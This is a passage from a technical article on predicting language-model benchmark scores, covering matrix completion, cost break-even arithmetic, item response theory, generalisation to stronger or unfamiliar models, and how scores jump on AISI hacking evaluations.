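| GPT-5.5 | no | 4.70 | 7.9% |
| BenchPress | no | 4.63 | 7.8% |

Without names, GPT-5.5 and BenchPress predict scores about equally well. This suggests that little more can be learned from the numbers alone, although GPT-5.5 was given the scores of only five other models, which the researchers had selected. BenchPress needs far less computation because it fills the whole matrix at once, while GPT-5.5 has to generate an answer for each score.

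Giving GPT-5.5 the names reduces the error by 1.2 points, and an obvious explanation is that it memorized leaderboards. All the hidden scores were public, and many belong to models from 2024 and 2025 whose results people have repeated across the web, so GPT-5.5 could sometimes be recalling the exact score.

But names may also give GPT-5.5 information that is fair to use, such as that one developer's models are good at coding or that a certain benchmark is unusually hard. The prompts with names also stated each benchmark's scale, unlike the anonymous ones, though this should matter only for the few benchmarks that don't use percentages. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but repeating it with scores published after GPT-5.5's training data ended could help. If the advantage disappeared, it had come mostly from memorized scores.

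Some evidence suggests that part of it will remain. In tests by Park and colleagues, GPT-5 was about as accurate on new results as on old ones, but the prompts left out the benchmarks' names, which made exact recall difficult even for the old results.

GPT-5.5 can't have memorized the scores of an unreleased model, and it can infer little from the model's name, but the benchmarks' names would still help it. Its prediction error would probably be between 3.50 and 4.70 points if about as many of the new model's scores were visible as in this test, and larger if only five were.

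## What is paid once, and what is paid for each new model?

Someone has to pay for a predictor before it can predict anything, so it saves money only if people use it on enough models. Let F be the one-time cost of building it, c the cost of predicting for one new model, and C the cost of evaluating that model without it. For n models, the predictor costs F + cn and the alternative costs Cn. The two are equal when

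n = F / (C − c)

Suppose a predictor takes 30 hours to build (F) and 1 hour to use on each new model (c), while ordinary evaluation takes 4 hours per model (C). The predictor saves 3 hours per model, so it breaks even after 30/3, or 10, models. Its average time per model over n models, F/n + c, is 4 hours at that point and falls to 1.3 hours after 100 models. If c is larger than C, the predictor never breaks even, and each extra model adds to the time lost.

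### MetaEvaluator's published costs

Pham and colleagues compare MetaEvaluator's running time with that of AGD and PseudoAutoEval, two methods that repeat hours of work for every new model.

| | MetaEvaluator | PseudoAutoEval | AGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the corpus, once | 2 hours | – | – |
| Training the predictor, once | 1 hour | – | – |
| Inference, per model | 0.3 minutes | 1.0 minute | 1.2 minutes |
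| Shift descriptor, per model | 0.4 minutes | – | – |
| Adapting or retraining, per model | 0.9 minutes | 2.8 hours | 3.2 hours |

Here F is 3 hours and c is 1.6 minutes, or 0.027 hours. MetaEvaluator breaks even with PseudoAutoEval at 3/(2.8 − 0.027), or 1.08 models, so it saves time from the second model onwards. It takes slightly less time than AGD even for one model. For 100 models, MetaEvaluator would take under 6 hours, PseudoAutoEval 280 and AGD 320.

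These two rival methods are slow, and the Top-k baseline, which needs no retraining, had a much smaller error than either. MetaEvaluator is more accurate than Top-k but not faster.

MetaEvaluator also can't save time on a dataset that already has labels. C is then just the time to run the model and mark its answers, and MetaEvaluator has to do that on its own labelled subsets anyway. It saves the work of labelling, which is done once per dataset however many models are evaluated. Suppose an expert needs 10 minutes to write each correct query. Writing a hundred queries would take 17 hours, but they would give an estimate about as accurate as MetaEvaluator's and could be reused for every later model. A hundred image labels at five seconds each would take eight minutes. The advantage over labelling therefore grows with the number of unlabelled datasets and hardly at all with the number of models.

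### Do the hours add up?

Two hours is very little time to make 2.49 million images, since it requires 346 images a second, or 86 on each of the four RTX 4090 graphics cards in the workstation that Pham and colleagues used. At one second per image, the four cards would need a week. The same two hours also have to cover 3.37 million SQL examples.

The dollar budget also suggests a longer job. Pham and colleagues allow $0.00015 to generate an image and $0.00003 to check it, and put the whole corpus at $946, of which about $380 is for generating the images. If four cards did that in two hours, each would cost about $48 an hour, but cards like these usually rent for less than a dollar an hour. Perhaps an outside service ran many machines in parallel, and the two hours is the waiting time rather than the total computing time. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

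In the SQL budget, generating, checking and executing a query costs $0.0005, or $1,700 for 3.4 million queries. The projected cost is only $490, enough to execute about one query in nine, so most of the queries that serve as correct answers may never have been run.

The published costs have no entry at all for running and scoring the reference pool. The predictor learns from the reference models' accuracies on 30,000 subsets, so each Text2SQL model in the pool may have to answer most of the 3.37 million questions, even if someone stores the answers and reuses them across subsets. At 50 questions a second, that takes about 19 hours per model. Measuring accuracy by the results that queries return also means executing every answer. At the paper's own price of $0.0004, this would cost about $1,350 for one reference model, more than the budget for the entire corpus. (Comparing the text of the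 queries instead would avoid this expense.)

The 1.6 minutes per new model are just as hard to explain. Adaptation takes three steps and each labelled subset has 10,000 examples, so if every step uses a different subset, the new model must process at least 30,000 examples, or more than 300 a second. A small image classifier can easily do this, but Llama-3-70B, one of the test models, almost certainly can't. Its weights take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per number, and the four cards have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. A compressed version might fit, but it would still have to generate hundreds of queries a second.

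Each step may also use many subsets, but Pham and colleagues don't say how many. MetaEvaluator was trained in batches of 64. If adaptation uses batches of the same size, three steps would use 192 subsets, containing well over a million different questions. Answering them at 50 a second would take around eight hours.

Pham and colleagues attribute the longer times for Text2SQL to generating queries, which suggests that they counted at least some of the time spent running the new model. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that they started timing after the model had been run and its outputs saved.

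The break-even point depends heavily on this omitted work. The table compares MetaEvaluator with PseudoAutoEval, adding one part of the work at a time. The assumed values are one second per image, 50 SQL questions a second and a pool of 20 Text2SQL models.

| Costs included | F | c | Saves time from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 3 hours | 1.6 minutes | model 2 |
| Slower image generation | 174 hours | 1.6 minutes | model 63 |
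| Running the reference pool | 549 hours | 1.6 minutes | model 198 |
| Running the new model on 30,000 questions | 549 hours | 11.6 minutes | model 211 |
| Running it on 192 subsets instead | 549 hours | about 8 hours | never |

Using the predictor could easily save a site that hosts thousands of models more than the initial 549 hours, but a company choosing among five models could save time overall only if someone else gave it the trained predictor.

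### Who paid for the records?

ModelLens takes little compute to train because it starts from results that already exist. Cai and colleagues trained it in 6 to 8 hours on one A6000 graphics card, and it then scored every combination in their tests in under 5 minutes. It never runs the new model, so c is close to zero. If running a candidate on a dataset takes 6 minutes, seven hours of training saves time once it replaces more than 70 runs. Running all 47,000 models in the collection on one dataset would take 4,700 hours.

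The training time does not include the 1.62 million evaluations that produced the records. At a dollar each, those evaluations would have cost $1.6 million. Developers and leaderboard operators paid for them, and ModelLens uses the results for free. ModelLens also provides less than MetaEvaluator, since it gives only a ranking.

BenchPress takes almost no computing to fit, so a developer's main cost is running the probe set. Suppose a full set of benchmarks costs $4,000 to run and five probes cost $100 in total. The developer saves $3,900 on each new model, starting with the first, because the one-time cost, F, is almost zero. If the developer had to buy the 2,604 known scores in the matrix at $100 each, F would be about $260,000 and the developer would break even after 67 models.

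MatrixFormer, the system in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, needs no fitting. Its developers pretrained it once on synthetic data, and the same network can fill in matrices from unrelated fields. But to predict benchmark scores, it still needs a matrix of other models' results as input.

Freely available records may become scarcer if prediction works well, because a developer who publishes five measured scores instead of 40 leaves fewer results for training the next predictor. Adding the 35 predicted scores to the matrix wouldn't help, because they contain no information beyond what is in the existing records and the five measurements.

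### Keeping the pool current

F recurs in practice, since new models and benchmarks keep arriving. Between May and August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos expanded their raw collection from 188 to 283 models and from 316 to 712 benchmarks. The number of scores nearly doubled, from 4,493 to 8,713, but the share of filled cells fell from 7.6% to 4.3% because the number of cells (models times benchmarks) more than tripled.

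Someone also has to reconcile conflicting scores. The August version keeps 2,756 alternative values alongside the main ones. When sources disagree, Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the release announcement, then the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face page and finally the leaderboards.

A matrix that nobody updates becomes less useful even if every score in it is correct. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their 84 models by release date and used BenchPress to predict the scores of the newest third, given three known scores for each model. Fitting BenchPress to the middle third gave significantly more accurate predictions than fitting it to the oldest third.

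They also recommend choosing the probe set again for each new version of the matrix. A new probe is useful only if enough older models have scores on it, which can be a problem for recent tests. One of the cheap probes, AIME 2026, is based on a 2026 maths contest, so nobody can run it on a model that its developer withdrew before the contest.

Retraining ModelLens every month would take only about 84 hours of computing a year. Gathering and cleaning the new records would probably cost more. Cai and colleagues didn't study how often retraining is needed.

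Keeping MetaEvaluator up to date takes more work because someone has to run each new reference model on the corpus and then repeat the hour of training. Training changes the shared weights, so every context vector fitted to the old weights has to be refitted, which could change the predicted score of an unchanged model.

If upkeep takes U hours a year, the predictor has to evaluate more than U/(C − c) new models a year to save more time than upkeep takes. For example, adding ten reference models at 19 hours each and doing twelve training runs would take 202 hours a year. If the predictor takes the published 1.6 minutes per model and the alternative is PseudoAutoEval, it would have to evaluate at least 73 new models a year.

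### Predicting the difficulty of a question

Costs can also be spread over single questions. Asking a model 50 questions instead of 5,000 is cheaper, but its average score then depends on how hard those 50 happen to be. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, correct for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They use its simplest version, the Rasch model:

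P(correct) = σ(a − d)

where a is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. With an ability of 0.8, it would get 86% of questions right at difficulty −1 and 45% at difficulty 1. Its average differs by 41 points between the two sets, but its ability is the same.

Estimating ability requires knowing the difficulties. Suppose a new model answers three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and gets the first two right and the third wrong. The best estimate of a is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number:

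σ(a + 1) + σ(a) + σ(a − 1) = 2

At a = 0.8 the three probabilities are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00, so the estimate is 0.8.

Adaptive testing uses this estimate to choose the next question, picking the one whose answer would give the most information. The information in an answer is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer, and it is largest when p is one half. If the remaining questions have difficulties of −2, 1 and 3, the information is 0.05, 0.25 and 0.09, so the next question is the one with difficulty 1. A correct answer raises the estimate to about 1.5, and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.3. The test stops when the estimate is precise enough. After the first three answers, the estimate is still very rough, with a standard error of 1.3.

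Estimating how difficult each question is takes the most work. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes the traditional method in school testing, in which examiners add new questions to real exams without counting them toward the score and see how many students get them right. For AI benchmarks, many models have to answer every new question. Truong and colleagues dropped any question that fewer than 30 models had answered, so by that standard 1,000 new questions require 30,000 answers. If an adaptive test then needs 47 questions per model and a random one needs 100, the adaptive test saves 53 answers per model, and it takes about 566 models to save 30,000.

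Truong and colleagues avoid most of this work by predicting a question's difficulty from its text. They passed each question, with a short description of its dataset, through the language model Llama-3-8B to get a list of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from these numbers. Estimating the difficulty of a new question then takes only one pass through Llama-3-8B and no answers from other models. They call this amortised calibration, because answers already collected are reused to estimate the difficulty of future questions.

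An error shared by all the predicted difficulties shifts the ability estimate by the same amount. If all three difficulties in the example were predicted 0.5 too low, the estimated ability would be 0.3 instead of 0.8. Models that took the same questions would still be in the right order, but comparing them with models that took other questions would be unfair. Such an error could easily occur with an unfamiliar kind of question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* notes that early methods for predicting difficulty from text, which relied on hand-designed features, may have transferred poorly between subjects.

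### How well does it work?

The study covers 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets in the HELM collection. If every model listed for a dataset answered all its questions, the models gave about 16 million answers, which other people again paid for. Truong and colleagues hid 20% of the known answers and predicted which were correct. They scored the predictions by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

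When each model had a single ability across all 22 datasets, the AUC on the hidden answers was 0.83. Giving each model a separate ability for every dataset raised it to 0.87. Versions of item response theory with more parameters for each question did no better than the Rasch model. Much of the predictive power came from the questions' difficulties rather than the models' abilities.

They also predicted ability from the computing power used in training, with a formula fitted to 67 models, and got an AUC of 0.82 for unseen models and questions. This method would evaluate a new model without running it on any questions. But the question difficulties alone would produce much of that AUC, so it is weak evidence that computing power predicts ability well.

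In another test, they estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. The AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.5 when the model's average score was used as the prediction. An AUC of 0.5 is expected in that case, because the average gives the same prediction for every question.

A fairer test used subsets of 100 questions chosen to be easy or hard. Ability estimates from both kinds of subset were consistent with the model's ability on the full dataset, while simple averages were too high on the easy subsets and too low on the hard ones. This is good evidence that the method corrects for question difficulty when the difficulties come from real answers.

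Difficulties predicted from text worked nearly as well as those estimated from answers, both in fitting the models' answers and in estimating their abilities. Replacing Llama-3-8B with Mistral 7B made little difference. Since difficulty accounts for so much of the AUC, bad predictions of difficulty should have been easy to notice.

Truong and colleagues tested adaptive question selection on 200 simulated test takers. It needed 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer. (The paper's introduction has a reduction "to 53%", which would mean 47% fewer.) The Rasch model generated the simulated answers, so the method's assumptions held exactly. Real models sometimes fail easy questions and pass hard ones for reasons that one ability score can't represent, so the reduction would probably be smaller for them.

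The paper also reports that 31 questions were enough for 95% reliability on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated abilities that comes from real differences instead of measurement error. Under the formula, 31 questions are too few. Each answer adds at most 0.25 to the information, so 31 answers give at most 7.75, and the error variance is at least 1/7.75, or 0.13. The simulated abilities have a variance of 1, which limits reliability to about 1/1.13, or 89%. Reaching 95% would take at least 76 questions. The percentage savings could still be right, because they compare two ways of choosing questions using the same measure.

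Adaptive testing also needs many questions at every level of difficulty. With a small question bank, the simulated tests didn't reach the target reliability within the same budget. That bank had 400 questions according to the text but 50 according to a figure caption, so it is unclear how large a bank has to be.

A question bank also needs upkeep, because questions can leak into training data. Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty. For each request, it writes 64 candidates, and the difficulty predictor picks the one closest to the requested difficulty. The average gap between requested and predicted difficulty was 0.15 on the difficulty scale. But the same predictor was used to choose the questions and to measure this gap, so the result doesn't show how hard the questions really are.

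In the better test, which used real answers, Truong and colleagues gave 35 language models the original AIR-Bench questions and two sets of 1,000 new ones that they had generated. For the eight models that they kept out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the new questions correlated at about 0.81 with those estimated from the originals. Eight models are too few to measure the correlation precisely, and all eight were open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Truong and colleagues still recommend that human experts review the generated questions before anyone uses them.

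## What happens when the new model is unlike those in the pool?

Some unseen models resemble the reference pool far more than others do. The eight models that Truong and colleagues left out of their calibration were all open models of moderate size, so the result may not hold for a model that is much larger, newer or built differently.

The easiest case is a new checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights) with an architecture already in the reference pool, such as another Llama model tuned for medicine. A later release is harder because training methods may have changed since the pool's last update. A new family, as DeepSeek once was, has no related models in the pool. A new model can also be stronger than every model in the pool, so the predictor has to predict scores higher than any it has learned from. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt,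 2025) tested this last case directly and found that most methods fail.

One model can be new in several of these ways at once. The table shows what each experiment mainly tests.

| What is new | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint | MetaEvaluator, with most test architectures in the pool | mean error of 3.06 points |
| The release date | ModelLens on 375 later models | weighted tau of 0.402 |
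| The family | ModelLens trained without 13 modern families | weighted tau of −0.075 |
| The strength | Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, predicting strong models from weak ones by regression | mean error of 13.6 points, against 2.9 for similar models |

### MetaEvaluator with fewer familiar architectures

Pham and colleagues measured how MetaEvaluator's error varies with coverage, which they define as the share of test architectures that also appear in the reference pool. The mean absolute error was 3.06 points when coverage was at least 75% and 7.47 points when it was below 25%.

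In MetaEvaluator's best case, the "unseen" models are new, but most have architectures similar to those of models already in the pool.

The difference is like that between labelling 143 random examples and labelling only 24. For a model that is right about 70% of the time, the first would give an average error of about 3.06 points and the second 7.47. MetaEvaluator is still ahead of the best rival methods, which missed by 9.6 to 9.7 points in the main tests, but its lead falls from more than 6 points to about 2.

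This is probably because the small context vector can't fit a model whose accuracy falls in a way that no reference model's does. Narrowing the training data also raised the error, to 5.23 points when at most half of MetaDataset's variety was available and to 6.84 with at most a quarter.

Coverage is a rough measure of familiarity. A Llama model trained on very unusual data counts as covered. The group below 25% can include familiar architectures, so it doesn't test only new families. Outsiders can't work out the coverage for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro because their architectures are secret.

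### ModelLens on later models

Cai and colleagues held out 375 models by release date, which for Hugging Face models meant the date the model's page was created or first described.

| Ranking method | Weighted Kendall's tau | NDCG@1 | Best model ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelLens | 0.402 | 0.929 | 0.9% |
| ZAP | 0.307 | 0.884 | 0.4% |
| Largest model first | 0.055 | 0.674 | 0.5% |
| Most downloaded first | −0.296 | 0.861 | 0.4% |

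NDCG@K grades the first K models on a recommended list. Each model earns credit for how good it really is, and the credit shrinks further down the list:

NDCG@K = (Σ credit of the model in place i / log₂(i + 1)) / (the same sum for a perfect list)

NDCG@1 measures only the quality of the top recommendation, and a perfect score is 1. A score of 0.929 means that ModelLens usually recommends a good model first, although it almost never picks the best one. But ranking by downloads scores 0.861 while ordering the models worse than chance. A high NDCG@1 is therefore easy to get on these data, and tau is a better measure of how well ModelLens ranks new models.

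### Removing 13 families

In a harder test, Cai and colleagues removed every record of 13 modern language-model families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek, from ModelLens's training data. They then used this version to rank 4,943 models from those families on 2,040 datasets, and compared it with the standard version, whose training data included those families.

| Measure | Families removed | Families seen |
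|---|---|---|
| Weighted Kendall's tau | −0.075 | 0.157 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.723 | 0.761 |
| Best model among the first ten | 77.5% | 76.7% |
| Best model ranked first | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| NDCG@30 | 0.748 | 0.849 |

With the families removed, the full ordering is no better than chance, yet NDCG@10 falls by only 0.037. Cai and colleagues conclude that ModelLens still finds the right group of strong candidates but can't rank them.

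Suppose two of seven models are much better than the rest. A predictor ranks those two first, but in the wrong order, and exactly reverses the other five. It gets 10 pairs right and 11 wrong, so the ordinary Kendall's tau is −0.05. Someone who tries the first two recommendations will still find the best model. If the two good models earn credits of 10 and 9, NDCG@2 is 0.98.

However, the weighted tau in this example would be about 0.25, because mistakes near the top count more and most of the mistakes are near the bottom. Ranking the top models well and the rest badly therefore can't fully explain a weighted tau of −0.075. Another part of the explanation is that NDCG@10 leaves out every list with fewer than ten models, while tau includes them all. A list of two models has a tau of either 1 or −1, so short lists can move the average a lot.

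An NDCG@10 of 0.723 is also hard to judge because Cai and colleagues don't report the score of a random order. If a list has ten models and their credits fall in even steps from 9 to 0, a random order scores 0.80 on average. With 30 models in even steps, it scores 0.57. In a list of ten, the best model is also certain to be among the first ten. The two versions may look so similar partly because short lists leave little room for them to differ.

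Losses are larger on the longer lists, where a shortlist would save the most work. NDCG@30, which covers only lists of at least 30 models, falls by 0.10. Among lists of at least 50 models, the share whose best model appears in the first 50 drops from 85% to 67%.

### Which families suffer most?

Cai and colleagues also break the results down by family. Each row below covers every list that includes at least one model from that family.

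| Family | NDCG@10, seen | NDCG@10, removed | Tau, seen | Tau, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.006 | −0.099 |
| Granite | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.134 | −0.126 |
| Llama | 0.870 | 0.786 | 0.568 | 0.135 |
| Gemma | 0.783 | 0.642 | 0.500 | 0.073 |
| OLMo | 0.773 | 0.612 | 0.244 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek | 0.775 | 0.607 | 0.592 | −0.050 |

NDCG@10 drops the most for DeepSeek, OLMo and Gemma. Cai and colleagues suggest that these families introduced architectures or training data unlike those of older families, so a model's size and description predict its results poorly. For instance, DeepSeek's largest models use only a small share of their parameters for each word, which makes their total size misleading. Cai and colleagues suggest that Yi and Granite have strengths and weaknesses more like those of older models.

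The explanation is plausible for DeepSeek, but the evidence in the table is mixed. OLMo's tau went up when ModelLens was trained without that family. Yi lost almost nothing on NDCG@10, but the standard version was also very poor at ordering the lists with Yi models. The figures for DeepSeek and OLMo come from about 250 and 200 lists, compared with more than 11,000 for Granite. Each list also includes models from other families.

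This test is harsher than predicting the performance of one new family. When DeepSeek appeared, a predictor could already have learned from Llama and Qwen, but the test removes all of these families at once. Because they led the progress of open models from 2023 to 2025, removing them also removes many of the strongest models. Removing one family at a time would separate the effect of a family being new from the effect of its models being stronger.

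ModelLens might also handle unknown families better if it had a trained stand-in for them, like the shared one that ID dropout trains for unknown models. In this test, each removed family kept its own embedding at its arbitrary, untrained starting values, which could add noise.

### The objection from the frontier

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt studied a slightly different kind of prediction. A new model answers 50 questions from a benchmark, and the predictor estimates its score on the whole benchmark, using the results of older models that have answered every question. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each.

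They divided the models in two ways. In the first, a random three quarters of the models served as the reference pool and the rest as new models, so the two groups were alike. In the second, the weakest half formed the pool and the strongest 30% were the new models. The table gives the mean absolute error in points for some of the methods.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
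| Average on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 50 random questions plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory (P-IRT) | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory with weighted questions (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

One simple method picks 50 questions at random and fits a regression that estimates the full score from the answers. When the new models are similar to those in the pool, it beats most methods that choose their questions carefully, and trying 10,000 random sets improves it only slightly. But when the new models are stronger, the regression has about three times the error of a plain average, which uses no other models.

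Regression can underestimate a new model that is much stronger than the older ones. In a simplified example, suppose the older models average 45%, and the fitted rule keeps 70% of a new model's distance from that average. A model that gets 55% on the sample receives an estimate of 45 + 0.7 × 10 = 52%. This adjustment usually improves the estimate, because a sample score above the average is often partly luck. A much stronger model that gets 90% receives 45 + 0.7 × 45 = 76.5%. If its true score is 90%, the estimate is 13.5 points too low, because the rule reduces the model's lead even though none of it was luck.

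Asking more questions helps the regression only a little. With 200 questions instead of 50, its error on stronger models falls from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error falls to 2.0.

For stronger models, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt recommend AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), or simply asking more random questions. AIPW starts from the new model's measured accuracy and uses the older models only to check whether the sample was unusually easy or hard:

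estimate = sample accuracy + u × (predicted accuracy on the other questions − predicted accuracy on the sample)

where u is the share of questions that the model has not answered. Suppose it answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 80% right. From the older models' answers, the predictor expects 78% on those 50 and 74% on the rest, so the sample was a little easy. The estimate is 80 + 0.95 × (74 − 78) = 76.2%. If both predictions were 20 points too low, the estimate would stay the same, because only their difference counts.

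AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but the average gain was only about 13%, and it shrank to 2% with 200 questions. For stronger models, no method beat a plain average that had twice as many questions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt write that this is true even among similar models, but there the regression missed by 2.9 points with 50 questions, while the plain average missed by 3.3 with 100.

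They then measured similarity by how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions. If both get 80% right and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5. Prediction errors tended to be larger for models less similar to the pool, even with AIPW, but the relationship is modest. For the simple regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

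### How far does the objection reach?

The split between weak and strong models is more severe than most real cases because it leaves out the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30%, so the predictor has to extrapolate across a gap. A developer testing a new release would normally have its immediate predecessors in the pool. But predictions can get worse even without a gap. When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used only source models below 80% accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet, the regression's estimates got worse as the new models' accuracy rose above that level.

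How poor the results are also depends on the method. Item response theory, which represents a model's ability as a point on an open-ended scale, did only slightly worse than the plain average on stronger models. It is much safer than the regression, though it loses the advantage it had among similar models.

*Scales++* (2025) suggests another way to depend less on the pool. Most methods choose questions by how past models answered them, but *Scales++* chooses them by their cognitive demands, so new models don't make the choice out of date. However, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that the choice of questions mattered much less than how the score is estimated from the answers. That estimate can still be wrong if it relies on older models.

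The study also did not test predictors that work across benchmarks. One such predictor, BenchPress, was still useful on 27 later releases when it had five scores for each. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not separate out the releases that were stronger than every earlier model, so their result only partly answers the objection. MetaEvaluator and ModelLens were not tested separately on such models either.

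### Forecasting the best model at a future date

Predicting scores above any in the pool requires an assumption about how progress continues. Li and Liu used a scaling law. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses the date, and forecasts the score of the best model at a future time without knowing anything about that model.

Their method has two steps. The first fits a straight line through the Elo ratings of the best models over time. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The second fits an S-curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

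Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

In a made-up example, the best model has an Elo of 1300 and scores 33%, Elo rises by 120 a year, and every 100 points of Elo adds 1 to the score's logit. After a year, the logit has risen from −0.71 to 0.49, so the forecast score is 62%.

Pimpale and colleagues tested six such methods on 38 models by repeatedly fitting them to earlier models and predicting later ones. For the best models of each period, predicting Elo from release date and then score from Elo had a root mean square error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting score directly from date. Replacing Elo with a general factor computed from several benchmarks reduced the error slightly, to 8.2, but they chose Elo because almost every leading model has a rating. These figures are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead, because few models lead the field and some of the test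 periods lasted only two months.

They then forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, Cybench uses security challenges, and RE-Bench uses machine-learning research tasks. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches an expert baseline.

| Benchmark | Forecast with a simple agent | Forecast with the best public agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
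| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – |

The simple agent gave a model little more than a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The forecast for the best agents also used leaderboard entries that had more elaborate software around the model.

The forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), among the highest scores published by then. The forecast for simple agents was much too low. Anthropic had already reported 77.2% in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) for an agent with only a command line and a file editor. That agent differed from the one in the forecast and may have had more computing time, but those differences can't easily explain a gap of 23 points.

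Pimpale and colleagues predicted the top score fairly well but missed the change in how models reached it. They had expected elaborate software to add 33 points, but most of that advantage had disappeared. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The new models probably did much of the work that the software had done for older ones.

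The uncertainty was also large. The 95% interval for when the best public agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, the interval for matching the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years is reasonable with so few data points, but it would be little use for planning.

### Learning from questions every model gets right

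A reference pool is also of little help once its best models get nearly every question right. The benchmark is then saturated, and a stronger new model gets the same score as they do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes looking at how a model solved the questions, using transcripts of its reasoning, messages and tool use.

To imitate saturation, the researchers used models released in one half-year as references and tried to predict the abilities of models released in the next. They called a question saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The predictor received only correct solutions to those questions, so it could not use scores to tell the models apart. The researchers used item response theory to calculate each new model's true ability from its answers to the remaining, harder questions.

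The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model judges which of two transcripts shows more ability. The method converts these judgments into an ability scale using the reference models' known abilities. In a simple version, if reference models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 get 0, 5 and 10 points from the judge, each 5 points correspond to 1 unit of ability. A new model that gets 15 points then has an estimated ability of 3, above every model in the pool.

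Across 16 new models in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 units for pairwise judging and 1.2 for the baseline. If the scale works like the Rasch model, an error of 0.5 would turn a true 50% chance of solving a question into a prediction of about 62%, and an error of 1.2 into about 77%.

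This 5.3-fold improvement is partly due to a weak baseline, which gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models and so, in effect, assumes no progress. A baseline that extended the recent trend, as Pimpale and colleagues do, would have been fairer and might have reduced the improvement.

The error of pairwise judging did not grow as new models pulled further ahead of the strongest reference model, while all the other methods got worse. Pairwise judging also beat the baseline on all six closed commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, in a coding test that hid every model's reasoning. A model stronger than those in the pool can still be predictable if the predictor can observe how it works.

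Predictions can be much less accurate when new models work differently from those in the pool. In maths, judging based on the models of late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. An underestimate of 2.5 units would make a question that a model had a 92% chance of solving appear to have a 50% chance. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, so the judge's unfamiliarity with long reasoning explains at most part of the error.

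Pairwise judging also failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year tests in maths and science. Its results were more consistent in coding and cybersecurity, but tests there were possible only from late 2025, after reasoning models had become common. Nobody yet knows how it would have performed in those two fields during the shift to reasoning models.

### A score that jumps from zero

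The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of expert-level hacking tasks that test specific skills in isolation. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025, but AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time.

AISI was not testing a predictor, but its results would have been hard for one to predict. Before April 2025, a column for these tasks in the performance matrix would have contained only zeros. With no differences between models, matrix completion could not have learned which other benchmarks go with success on these tasks, so it would have had no basis for predicting anything except another zero.

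A score that counts only complete successes can also jump when a model improves modestly at each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get through all of them. If the model has a 90% chance of completing each step, independent of the others, it completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step it succeeds 52% of the time, and at 99.5% it succeeds 85% of the time.

One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. A matrix that recorded steps completed would have given a predictor more information than one that recorded only full successes.

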